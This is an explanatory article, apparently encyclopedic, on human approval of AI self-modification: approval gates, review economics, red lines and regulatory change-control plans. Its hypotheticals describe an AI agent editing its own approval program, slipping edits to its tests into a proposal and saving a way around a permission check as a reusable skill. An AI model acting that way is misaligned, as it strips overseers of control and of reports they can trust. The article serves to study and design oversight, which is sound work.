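# Human approval of AI self-modification, and when oversight can be relaxed

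## What is human approval of AI self-modification, and why is it asked for?

Human approval of AI self-modification is an arrangement in which an AI system may propose changes to itself, but no change takes effect until a person accepts it. Self-modification here includes changes to the system's weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), prompts, tools, code and training process, as well as to the AI systems that will replace it. For decades the idea applied only to hypothetical machines. It became a practical matter once AI companies began using their own models to build the next ones, and people now disagree about how much of that work should wait for a human decision, and for how long.

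Suppose a company runs a coding agent, an AI system that works through programming tasks by reading files, editing them and running commands. Its written instructions tell it to run the full set of tests, which takes twenty minutes, before it hands in any work. The agent goes through its own logs, finds that it spends most of its time waiting, and proposes a new line telling it to run only the tests for the files it changed. This would make the agent faster and might well be fine, but it would also let through any mistake in one file that breaks something in another. Under an approval rule, an engineer has to accept the new line before it takes effect, whereas without the rule the agent edits its own instructions and carries on.

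### What an AI system can change

The agent could save the same twenty minutes in other ways. It could write itself a new tool, a test-runner that checks less and finishes sooner. It could remove the testing step from the surrounding code, the ordinary program that gives the model its tasks and determines when each one is done. Its developers could let it retrain its own weights on records of jobs it finished quickly. The habit of skipping tests would then be stored in billions of numbers, which nobody can read the way they read an instruction. It could change the training process, for instance by editing the formula that scores a model's work so that it rewards speed more and thoroughness less. Or it could build the same bias into the design of its successor, the model that the company will run next year.

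Whether a successor belongs on that list is debatable. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in that phrase is. The question is fair because a new model is a separate set of weights, and the old one can keep running beside it. But there is a practical reason to include successors. Companies improve AI largely by training new models, so a rule that covered only edits to a running system would miss much of what people worry about, which is a chain of systems that each shape the next.

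*Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026) offers a more formal way to sort these changes, ranking the decisions inside any computer system by when they become fixed. The top level is purpose, which covers what the system is for and what counts as correct. Below it come design, then implementation (the code), then policy (settings and trained weights), then runtime, where the system applies its current policy to one event at a time. A choice at each level determines which choices exist at the level below. Decisions at higher levels are rarer and matter much more. This suits human approval, because nobody could sign off every runtime decision, which can take nanoseconds, and nobody needs to, since each one hardly matters on its own. The ordering becomes less helpful if AI starts producing new code and designs faster than people can look at them.

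Tan also distinguishes who carries out a decision from who may change how it is made. The coding agent already decides how to do its work. Approval schemes mostly leave that alone and restrict what Tan calls revision authority, which in the example is the authority to rewrite the line about tests. But Tan does not want a person involved in every revision, and calls a system "AI-native" only when an AI rewrites the implementation on its own, subject to a verification procedure and with a tested fallback, while humans keep control of purpose and correctness. Some serious proposals therefore put the human decision a level or two above the individual change.

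### Who decides, and what happens if nobody does

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each change before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, changes proceed while a person watches and can intervene. Suppose the agent proposes its new testing line at two in the morning. In the loop, the line waits until an engineer wakes up and accepts it. On the loop, the line takes effect at once, and the engineer finds a notice in the morning and can restore the old one. The practical difference is whether a change takes effect when nobody responds. An approval gate is the point in a development process that a change cannot pass without authorisation.

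The other distinction is how much of the work people still direct. In AI-assisted development, AI does part of the work of building better AI while people set the goals and decide what to adopt. In autonomous self-improvement, AI plans, carries out and adopts the improvements without human decisions. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is self-modification in which each improved version helps to produce the next. It can happen under either arrangement, which is one reason the public debate is so confused. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press report from September 2026, found that leading companies define the term differently. Some count any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others count only a fully autonomous process.

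AI self-modification has been going on for years under the loose definition. John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist quoted in the Los Angeles Times piece, points out that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. No company claims to have achieved it under the strict definition. Anthropic reports that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. Elon Musk said in March that humans were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" on improvements to xAI's Grok models, and that full automation might come by the end of the year and no later than 2027.

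Most real cases fall in between, and they are hard to tell apart. *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Jackson, makes how to do so one of the opening questions of a series from the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit. The amount of work AI does is a poor guide. A company whose models write most of its code (Anthropic put its own figure at 80% in May 2026) can still be on the assisted side if people really decide what goes in, but not if they click "accept" on everything, even if they are formally in charge. *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal post by an OpenAI employee who thinks fear of recursive self-improvement has become overblown, still insists that humans should remain in control of AI development "not just in name but in actual fact".

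### From Good's machine to the Beijing red line

In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Salvaggio traces today's talk of recursive self-improvement to this passage. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. If anything, this condition relies on the machine to solve the control problem, rather than requiring humans to approve its designs.

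*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) proposes a much more concrete scheme. It is a book-length design document from the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky worried that a system could become able to improve itself very fast before its goals were in order, because that ability depends on its computing power and how well it rewrites its own code, not on how much its builders have taught it about human values. In that case, he proposed, the programmers should ask the system to hold off while they catch up. He called this temporary delay a "controlled ascent", meaning "Slow down and ask for directions."

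For a primitive system, the mechanism is only a counter. Yudkowsky was thinking of something like Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's earlier program, whose rules of thumb could rewrite other rules of thumb, including the ones that did the rewriting. Suppose such a program makes 1,000 improvements on an ordinary day. Each improvement adds one to the counter, and the program checks the total every time because a lot can happen between hourly checks. A programmer can press a switch that validates every improvement made up to half an hour earlier. If 50,000 improvements accumulate without validation, the system stops improving itself but keeps running. If the total still reaches 51,000, the system saves its state and shuts down. If the programmers take a two-week holiday and improvements continue at the normal pace, they return to about 14,000 unvalidated improvements and a system that is still running.

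Nobody in this scheme reads the changes one by one. They take effect immediately, as they do with a human on the loop, but the process eventually stops if no human responds, as it would with a human in the loop. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a counter would miss a jump in the quality of improvements, or a system that became dangerous within its first 50,000 improvements. He called the scheme a makeshift safeguard that should go into every self-improving system anyway, because it takes so little to add. He also thought it could only be temporary. Past a certain level of sophistication, a safeguard would hold only if the system's own goals supported it, and a permanent delay was "probably impossible to justify" in any sound goal system. The Singularity Institute later similarly described its main approach as promoting AI with benevolent motivations that are "reliably stable under self-improvement".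 On that view, human approval is an interim measure while people build a system that doesn't need it.

A vaguer version of the idea gained wider support in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed. Principle 22 says that systems designed to improve or copy themselves recursively, in a way that could lead to rapid growth, must be subject to "strict safety and control measures". It does not require human approval. Principle 16 comes closer because it has humans choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", but they could choose to delegate approval too. The California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) repeats principle 22 word for word.

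The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out, as its first red line, any AI system that is "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability. The statement came out of the second meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. According to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the participants included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and they presented the text to senior Chinese officials the day after the meeting.

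The wording of the IDAIS statement is stricter than it first looks. Because it says "able to", a system that could upgrade itself unaided would cross the line even if it never did so. The statement also requires both human approval and assistance, so if an AI did all the work of building its successor and a person only approved it, there would arguably be no assistance. IDAIS put the burden of proof on developers, who should show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. The statement was made by scientists and is not binding, and governments that have since considered rules on the subject have not adopted it word for word. It also doesn't define "improve itself". If the phrase covers any contribution to a better successor, ordinary AI-assisted development depends on daily human approval and assistance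 to stay within the line, but if it covers only fully autonomous improvement, AI systems are still some way from crossing it.

### Why small risks add up

One reason to have a person check an AI system's changes to itself, even if nearly all of them are harmless, is that the changes come in sequences, so small risks add up. Suppose developers want a system to report its own mistakes, and each new version keeps that property with probability 0.99. The probability that the property survives 50 changes is 0.99^50, or about 0.61.

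If a reviewer catches 80% of the failures, the developers can throw those versions away and keep the previous one, which still has the property. The chance of losing the property at any step then drops from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of keeping it through 50 steps rises to about 90%.

| Successive versions | No review | Review catches 80% of failures | Review catches 98% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
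| 10 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.37 | 0.90 |

Review helps a great deal over 50 versions, but over 500, a reviewer who is 80% effective still leaves the developers more likely than not to have lost the property. This reasoning underlies a demand in *What I Think, If Not Why*, another text by Yudkowsky. In its default scenario, a system makes changes that are net improvements but "may introduce value drift", until it becomes clever enough to lock in whatever values it has by then. In the scenario Yudkowsky hopes for, every change carries a guarantee strong enough to survive a billion modifications in a row. A 0.99 probability of getting through a billion steps requires a failure rate of about one in 100 billion per step. No human reviewer will ever be that reliable, and Yudkowsky was asking for something closer to proof.

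The arithmetic rests on three assumptions that may not hold. The first is that each version has an independent 1% chance of losing the property. If the 1% instead expresses doubt about whether the training method preserves the property at all, the property survives 50 versions with probability 0.99, the same as it survives one. The second is that a lost property stays lost, though developers who notice the problem three versions later can often go back to an earlier version. If either assumption is wrong, the unreviewed figures are too pessimistic. The third is that a reviewer who catches 80% of failures in today's system will keep doing so. The reviewer may catch far fewer by version 40, when the changes come from a much more capable system. The table is therefore not a forecast, but it does show that a failure rate that is tolerable for one change can be intolerable for a policy of accepting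 changes.

### What a review is worth

Compounding gives a reason to review, but reviews take time and money, and the argument so far doesn't show how to compare the two. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provides a simple model for doing so. In it, a robot wants to take an action but is uncertain of the action's value to a human, U. The robot can act immediately, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields zero, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

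If the human judges her own interests correctly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting for her decision therefore yields the larger of U and zero, with an average value of E[max(U, 0)], where E is the average over the possible values of U. Without her, the robot does best to act if U is positive on average and switch off otherwise, which yields max(E[U], 0). Waiting is never worse on average, and it is better on average whenever U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that, by the same logic, free information never hurts someone who uses it well.

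To apply this to self-modification, let U be the net value of a proposed change, and let the developer, who decides whether changes must wait for a person, take the robot's place. The original game has no charge for asking, so a cost has to come off:

Value of a review = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) − cost of the review

Suppose 99.5% of the changes an AI system proposes are worth +1 each, and 0.5% are worth −100. A developer who accepts everything gets an average of 0.995 − 0.5 = 0.495 per change, a decent return that makes skipping review tempting. A perfect reviewer blocks all the bad changes and raises the average to 0.995, a gain of 0.50 per change. A reviewer who catches only 60% of the bad changes raises it to 0.795, a gain of 0.30. Even this mediocre reviewer is worth keeping if each review costs less than 30% of the value of a good change.

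That reviewer never rejects a good change, which is an optimistic assumption. If she also rejects one good change in ten, the gain falls to about 0.20. If her decisions are unrelated to quality, review makes things worse. Rejecting 10% of proposals at random leaves 0.446 per change, compared with 0.495 with no reviewer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly observe that a human who presses their robot's off switch regardless of U is no more useful than a bolt of lightning. Their example of a bad supervisor is a toddler alone in a self-driving car, where it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

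For human supervisors who are fallible but not useless, they derive a formula for the gain from waiting. If the belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain is σ² times a measure of how closely the human's approval tracks U, minus the size of μ times the probability that the human overrides the robot's best guess. Review therefore helps when people are very unsure what a change will do and the reviewer can tell good changes from bad ones. It helps least when the kind of change is familiar and the reviewer is a poor judge. A bell curve fits the example above badly, though, because nearly every change there is slightly good and a few are terrible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both that assumption and the assumed pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics of the beliefs and irrationality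 involved.

The model has other limits. It covers a single decision, but a bad change to a training process can damage every later version, so the −100 has to include that later damage. It also treats the human as the only source of information about U. Where automatic tests already catch most of the bad changes, a person adds only what the tests miss. Finally, the model depends on beliefs that someone has to supply. If the AI system itself judges which changes are worth showing to a person, overconfidence will make review look less valuable than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

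With those caveats, the formula gives a condition for relaxing oversight: dropping a review is reasonable only when its benefit is smaller than its burden. Hardly anyone would dispute that principle, but people do dispute the inputs, and the answer depends heavily on them. If bad changes were ten times rarer, at one in 2,000, the reviewer who catches 60% of them would add only 0.03 per change, so almost any burden would be too much. If the rate stayed at 0.5% but each bad change lost 1,000, accepting everything would lose about 4 per change. The 60% reviewer wouldn't be good enough either, because the bad changes she missed would still outweigh all the good ones. Without a reviewer who catches more than about 80% of the bad changes, the best policy in that case would be to accept none.

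Some people estimate the loss as very high, including Yudkowsky, who counted an unfriendly AI with more than human ability as a "total loss for humanity". Salvaggio regards the intelligence explosion as speculative, and notes that the company reporting some of the most striking progress towards it was about to sell shares to the public. *Iron Makes Iron* emphasizes the medical progress, economic growth and national security that a country might give up by restricting the use of AI to improve AI.

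The value of review also depends on whose gains and losses go into U. Suppose a company in the worked example gets the full benefit of each good change but bears only a fifth of the harm from a bad one, with the rest falling on other people. For the company, a bad change lowers U by 20, and the 60% reviewer adds 0.06 per change, compared with 0.30 when everyone's losses are counted. If each review lowers U by 0.10, the company gains by dropping review even though everyone taken together loses.

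## How does an approval gate work?

The calculations above assumed that a reviewer sees each change before it takes effect, and that rejecting a change stops it. Both assumptions depend on the controls around her. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes four. Modification boundaries limit what the system may change. Pre-commit gating keeps a change away from the running system until someone has tested it. Independent verification and authorisation separates whoever proposes a change from whoever decides on it. Lineage and recovery keeps enough of a record to find a bad change later and undo it, along with anything that resulted from it. Gong and colleagues drew these principles from a survey of earlier work and didn't test them together, so they are best read as a checklist.

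### One change, from proposal to rollback

A coding agent might propose running only the tests for the files it changed. At a company with an approval gate, it writes the new line into a proposal, separate from the instructions it is currently running on. It adds its reason (logs full of twenty-minute waits) and a prediction (jobs will finish faster without letting more errors through). The agent is only allowed to propose the change. If it could edit its live instructions, the engineers might find the change only after it had taken effect. The prediction can also be used to check the change. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes open software for running AI agents that automatically closes any proposal whose measured effect doesn't match what the proposer predicted.

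An ordinary program then checks the proposal against a list of permitted changes. People decide what is on the list, and the program only applies it. The list permits a new line in the agent's instructions, but not edits to the security tests or the agent's own permissions. Gong and colleagues also exclude those edits for a coding agent. Without this check, the agent could bundle its new line with a small edit to the test suite, and every later step would then rely on tests the agent had changed.

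Next, the company tries the line on a copy of the agent in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from real work. Suppose it replays 1,000 old jobs, some with planted errors in which an edit to one file breaks another. The agent misses one of these errors under the old instructions and nine under the new line. Whoever owns the tests decides what counts as a pass, so neither the agent nor the team that wants the speed-up should own them. Without these tests, the reviewer has only the agent's account to go on. But a pass shouldn't release the change by itself. Gong and colleagues treat the tests as evidence for a decision that someone else makes.

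The gate now assembles the evidence: the exact wording that changed, the test results with the failures listed, the other components that depend on this line, and the drafts that the agent considered and dropped. The dropped drafts are easy to forget, but a reviewer who sees only the chosen one can't tell whether the selection process added risk. Gong and colleagues give an example with two equally likely proposals, one leading to harmful actions 10% of the time and the other 30%. The average risk is 20%, so if the selection process always picks the riskier proposal, perhaps because it completes more tasks, selection adds ten percentage points. If the agent writes the summary itself, the reviewer may see only "saves fifteen minutes, tests pass". The next section covers how well people judge even good evidence.

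An engineer with the power to refuse then decides whether to approve the line. Suppose she rejects it as written but would accept a version that also runs the full tests every night. That version must go back through testing, because her approval should cover only the exact text that the company tested. Otherwise anyone, including the agent, could change the line after she approves it and before it is released. Soni's software applies a similar rule to individual actions. Each approval produces a single-use digital token for one specific action, which cannot run without it.

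The release system can ship only changes that have a valid approval. Once she approves the amended line, the system publishes it as, say, version 42, with her name and links to the proposal and test results. Without version records, nobody could work out which instructions were in force when an error got through. The new version might apply to 5% of jobs at first, which engineers call a canary release.

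Somebody other than the agent then has to monitor the change and have the authority to stop it without first finding the engineer who approved it. Suppose that after two weeks, the kinds of errors planted in the test are reaching customers twice as often, because some code ships in the afternoon and the full tests run at night. The replayed jobs couldn't have revealed this because none of their code shipped. Without monitoring, the change would stay in place until customers complained.

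Going back to version 41 takes seconds, and the person on duty should be able to do it alone, since it restores something the company already approved. Undoing the effects of version 42 may take much longer. Gong and colleagues compare two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once without saving it, while the other saves it as a reusable skill, gets a high score and uses it again, and a model trained on those jobs may learn it too. Likewise, the agent in this example may have saved a note that slow tests are safe to skip, and restoring the old instructions wouldn't delete that note. The company would have to trace everything version 42 produced, isolate or retest it, and check that the agent doesn't go back to skipping slow tests. A later section covers how fully each kind of change can be undone.

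### Why the gate must be out of the agent's reach

An approval gate fails if the agent can edit it. The agent could change one line in the sign-off program so that no answer within an hour counts as approval. It might do this without any hostility towards its engineers, because it was looking for delays to remove and waiting for approval is a delay.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, try to prove that a safety rule has to sit outside a self-modifying program. They study an idealised program that contains a complete description of itself, and that produces its successor in one step:

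e′ = M(V(f_T(e)))

Here e is the program's current source code. The simulator f_T runs that code for at most T steps, V evaluates the result, and M writes the new source code, e′. Zhang and colleagues' main theorem is that any program of this kind can reach any source code through some sequence of steps, so it can overwrite any safety rule written into its source. Having V reject such changes doesn't help, because V is part of the source too. They conclude that only a boundary outside the program can preserve a rule unconditionally.

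As worded, the theorem is too strong. By the paper's own definition, a program takes each step using the M and V that it has stored, so it has exactly one possible future. A program whose M always returns the source code unchanged meets the definition but never turns into anything else. The proof avoids this problem by giving the program a different M, which works through all possible strings one after another, and a V that accepts everything. This shows only that nothing in the design makes any part of the code immune to change. Whether a safety rule survives depends on what M does, and a program whose M never changes the rule or the code that applies it would keep the rule permanently.

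The weaker result still supports an outside boundary, though for a different reason. To rely on an internal rule, developers need to know how the system will modify itself in every later round, including after it has rewritten the part that does the modifying. They don't need to know this if the rule is stored where the system can't change it.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it meets a given performance target. As they argue, this is a reason not to trust the system's evaluation of its own changes, but the same limit applies to any outside test and to any fixed procedure a human reviewer might follow. A gate can work despite this limit if it refuses every change it can't verify, but it will also refuse some good changes.

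Zhang and colleagues call human-in-the-loop governance a "structural necessity" for systems approaching the level of self-knowledge that they describe. But their formal result requires only an external boundary, which they say could take the form of software, hardware or institutions. A read-only disk would qualify, as would an automatic checker on a computer that the agent can't reach, even if no person reviewed individual changes. They justify the human requirement by claiming that human and institutional oversight is currently the only such boundary, but ordinary file permissions seem to be a counterexample. Human review doesn't guarantee a boundary if the reviewer's decision passes through software that the agent can edit.

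So the paper supports keeping the gate outside the agent and is neutral on whether a human should operate it. Zhang and colleagues also say the evidence doesn't show that today's language models meet their formal conditions. The practical reason for an external gate doesn't depend on a theorem, because an agent with write access to a file can change the file.

### Why the proposer shouldn't approve

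An approval gate that the agent can't tamper with can still be useless if the reviewer judges proposals the same way the agent does. Suppose the company has a second copy of the agent's model review each proposal. Whatever led the first copy to conclude that skipping tests was harmless will probably convince the second copy too. Gong and colleagues warn that a different verifier isn't necessarily an independent one, because evaluators with shared training data can share blind spots. A human reviewer may not be independent either. An engineer whose bonus depends on faster jobs is formally separate from the agent but shares its goal.

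Separation matters most when the proposal concerns the evaluator itself. If the agent proposes a new test suite and passes every test in it, the result is little evidence that the agent has improved. Gong and colleagues recommend scoring the same saved versions of a system with both the old evaluator and the new one. If the new suite passes versions that the old one failed, the standard has changed and the agent hasn't improved. They also require that approval for such a change stay with an authority that the change can't alter or replace. For a new test suite, a person or a protected system outside the suite has to decide whether to adopt it.

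### Tighten automatically, loosen by hand

Requiring a person to approve every change takes a lot of work, and Soni's software reduces it by treating changes that tighten its policy differently from changes that loosen it. The software scores each action an agent tries to take by how novel or risky it looks, and the score determines whether the action goes ahead, goes ahead with a notification, or is blocked. The system may propose changes to these policy rules. A fixed program determines whether each proposal makes the policy stricter or looser, ignoring what the proposer claims. A stricter policy can take effect automatically if it passes the tests, but a human must always accept a looser one.

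In Soni's demonstration, the system used evidence from near misses to propose lowering the notification threshold from 0.80 to 0.59. An action that scored 0.70 used to go ahead without notice but would now alert someone. The proposal passed every stage and took effect automatically. Raising the threshold back to 0.80 would have needed a person's approval.

The proposal format is also a safeguard. The system can use it to propose a new threshold or a newly blocked category, but it can't propose edits to the tests, the limits on automatic changes or the verifier, because the format has no terms for them.

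Soni tested several parts of the approval process, which reuses two earlier sets of tests. In one, the software blocked all 432 attempts to trigger real actions with malicious instructions hidden in text. In the other, tuning the thresholds cut the share of missed detections to zero on three sets of recorded data, from 0.50, 0.58 and 0.67, with no false alarms. Soni also had a program search all 291 reachable states of a simplified model of the control logic, and in none of them did an action get through without an approval token. When he deliberately broke the model to allow such a bypass, the program found it in four steps, which shows the search can at least detect a failure.

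This is decent evidence that the control logic does what Soni intended, but much weaker evidence that the rule can govern self-modification. The demonstration includes one tightening and no loosening. The simplified model leaves out the learned component that assigns the scores, and a threshold of 0.59 does nothing about a dangerous action that this component scores at 0.30. Soni also acknowledges that all the results come from his own test suite.

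He argues that an unattended system under this rule can "only converge toward caution". That's true of the thresholds, but a more cautious setting can cause problems elsewhere. If a lower notification threshold sends someone 200 notifications a day instead of 20, they may stop reading them. A stricter block could stop an agent from installing a security update. Tests for false alarms will catch some of these problems, but only in situations that resemble the recorded data. Because automatic changes can only tighten the settings, a person also has to loosen them occasionally when they become too strict.

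Many changes are neither clearly stricter nor clearly looser. Skipping tests is clearly looser, but if the company retrains the agent's weights, the agent might become more careful about tests and less careful about deleting files. A program can't rank that change until someone decides how much each habit matters.

Soni uses a different rule for changes to what the system can do. The software adopts these without human approval if they produce a strict, verified gain and survive adversarial testing. The tests must be fresh, the system must be unable to edit the acceptance criteria, and the change must be reversible in one step. An outside check has to establish correctness, so the model's own confidence doesn't count. In one run, this gate let a small model raise its accuracy from 20% to 70% by adopting a strategy it had proposed, and rejected a candidate that only made the model more confident.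 It is slightly odd that a human has to approve a higher notification threshold but not a large jump in ability. Whether that is reasonable depends on how good the automatic check is, which a later section examines.

### Levels of authority

Another way to save human effort is to grant authority in stages. In *ARYA*, Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) propose six levels of authority for a system made up of many small, specialised models. They are the chief executive and chief technology officer of the company that sells the system, so the scheme is the developer's own and has no official standing. The last column of the table applies their levels to the coding agent's original 2 a.m. proposal.

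| Level | What the system may do | Human role | The proposed testing line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, manual | Nothing by itself | Operator | An engineer would have to think of it |
| A2, propose only | Propose a change | Decision-maker | Waits, then an engineer approves it and makes the edit |
| A3, human approve | Propose, then act once approved | Approver | Waits, then the agent makes the edit |
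| A4, auto with notify | Act and notify a human | Monitor | Takes effect, and an engineer finds a notice |
| A5, full auto | Act within set constraints | Supervisor | Takes effect if it is within the constraints |
| A6, open-ended self-improvement | Modify its own design, subject to formal verification | Auditor | Takes effect, as could a redesign of the agent |

The steps between levels are very unequal. Going from A2 to A3 changes little except who makes the edit. Going from A3 to A4 ends human approval of individual changes, moving the human from in the loop to on the loop. The step to A6 widens what the system may change. Because the steps differ so much, it would make more sense to set a level for each kind of change than a single level for the whole system, for example A4 for the wording of status messages and A2 for anything that touches training code. Gong and colleagues similarly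 want stronger safeguards for changes that are broader in scope, last longer or can spread further.

Somebody also has to decide when the level changes. In ARYA, the limits on self-improvement widen as the system builds a track record and shrink after incidents. The company's military guidance software defaults to A3, but the end user can adjust it. A customer who can change A3 to A5 in the settings has more authority than the person who approves individual actions.

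At the highest level, ARYA relies on what its developers call an "unfireable" safety kernel, a separate service that must sign every operation that changes the system. Proposed self-modifications go through five checks, ranging from a code scan of about a millisecond to a full set of regression tests lasting up to a minute. The kernel signs at the third check, before the sandbox trial and regression tests, so it signs without knowing their results, though a change that fails them is still rejected. Dobrin and Chmiel also say that the system can improve its own safety validation, with a formal proof that each modification preserves the required safety properties. Such a proof covers only the properties that someone has specified. By Gong and colleagues' principles, changes to safety validation are the kind that most need an outside authority, but the human at A6 is an auditor who reviews changes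 after they are made.

It's hard to know how well any of this works in practice. The evidence comes from the company itself, and the white paper is inconsistent about whether the system is in production in three industries or seven.

### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators faced a milder version of this problem earlier. A manufacturer may want to keep retraining the AI in a device after it goes on sale, but applying to the regulator for every significant update would be slow. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore accepts predetermined change control plans. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that a manufacturer includes its planned changes in the original marketing application and, if the FDA authorises them, can make them later without applying again. The FDA issued final guidance in December 2024 and a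 further edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

*FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, by Vecchione, outlines the three parts of a plan. Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. In the description of modifications, the company might state that it will retrain the software twice a year on images from new scanner models. The modification protocol sets out how it will develop, validate and introduce each update: where the images come from, which scans it holds back for testing, and the minimum share of strokes that the new version must detect. The impact assessment covers what could go wrong, such as an update that improves results on new scanners but worsens them on old ones, and how the protocol would catch this. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company carries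 out each update itself. Extending the software to look for tumours as well would fall outside the plan, so the ordinary rules would apply.

Humans still approve the changes, but they approve a whole class at once, along with the test each change must pass. Hospitals can use the retrained software without an FDA reviewer seeing it first.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision for systems it classes as high-risk. These must go through a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements. Under paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after release, however, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance, at the initial assessment, and recorded it in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128* page, which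 gives the reasoning behind the rule, adds that the assessment should have covered those changes. Its examples of changes that can require a new assessment include a new software architecture and a new intended purpose.

The FDA gives approval independently of the manufacturer, but the AI Act lets providers of many high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. In those cases, the same company can decide which future changes to allow, assess them and then make them.

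This approach could carry over well to narrow changes in general-purpose AI. The coding agent's company might approve in advance any rule for skipping tests, provided that the agent still catches 99% of the errors in a fixed set of 500 planted ones and that nobody on the agent's side can alter the set. The agent could then try dozens of rules without asking for approval each time, and an engineer would review any other change.

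Changes to a general-purpose model's weights are harder to test because the model has no single job. A few thousand scans can cover most of what matters for the stroke software. But training a general-purpose model to program faster could also change how it answers medical questions or how readily it follows instructions, and a protocol written with coding in mind wouldn't check either.

Changes are also hard to describe in advance, because a self-improving system is useful largely for finding improvements nobody had thought of. A plan broad enough to cover those improvements, such as "any change that raises the benchmark score", describes almost nothing. If the plan is precise, a person still has to review the most novel proposals. That may be the right outcome, but it means approval in advance saves the least effort on the changes that people find hardest to judge.

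Stroke software covered by a medical plan doesn't choose its own test scans or write the report on how it performed. A coding agent may well choose its own tests and report the results, because companies use it to write tests and analyse results. AI companies therefore have to deliberately build the separation between proposer and approver that a medical device has almost automatically.

A plan authorises a series of changes, so it also matters which version each update is compared with. If each update may lower the detection rate by up to 0.2 percentage points compared with the previous version, fifty updates could lower it by ten points without breaking the rule. Comparing every update with the version that people originally approved keeps the total loss within 0.2 points, at least on what the test measures. Even then, Gong and colleagues consider it an open problem whether changes that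 are safe one at a time remain safe in combination.

The approach would fit successor models least well. Under the reasoning in Recital 128, a model with a new architecture can be a new system that needs a fresh assessment, even if the developer planned for it carefully. Article 43(4) wouldn't apply to a model that a company uses only internally to build the next one, unless that use counted as high-risk.

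## Can people meaningfully approve changes they did not write?

An approval gate can have good tests, a reviewer with real authority and software that the agent can't alter, and still let a bad change through because the reviewer didn't read it properly. This also happens when people review human colleagues' work, but AI makes it more likely by producing changes faster than people can read them, and perhaps by making people worse at reading them.

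### More code than people can read

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

The 80% is the share of merged production lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. It may be slightly low, because the attribution misses some of Claude's work and the other 20% includes files that ordinary programs generate. Company leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. Either way, the figure measures only who wrote the code, not who decided to merge it.

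Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, and it gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, has written a personal analysis of the figure, which some of his colleagues disagree with. One of his caveats is that AI may use more lines to do the same job. In a METR experiment from early 2025, developers wrote an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by the central estimate of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to about 4.4. Some of the extra code is also barely useful, and people would never have written it by hand. The average covers anyone who contributed code in the past twelve months, so it can also move when the mix of contributors changes.

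These are good reasons to doubt that Anthropic's engineers get eight times as much done, but most of them don't make review easier. If an agent takes 183 lines to do what a person would do in 100, the reviewer has to read all 183. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need eight hours a day to give eight times as much code the same attention.

Anthropic discloses much less about who reviews all this. It says engineers direct and review Claude's work, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge, and human review has become a bottleneck. It doesn't say what share of changes a person reads, or how closely. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, collect remarks suggesting that some people in the industry read very little. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI,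 wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A few remarks from enthusiastic users don't show what is typical, but Bodkin and colleagues also examined leading open-source AI projects and found that code output had risen while human review comments per line had fallen.

### What one company did when output doubled

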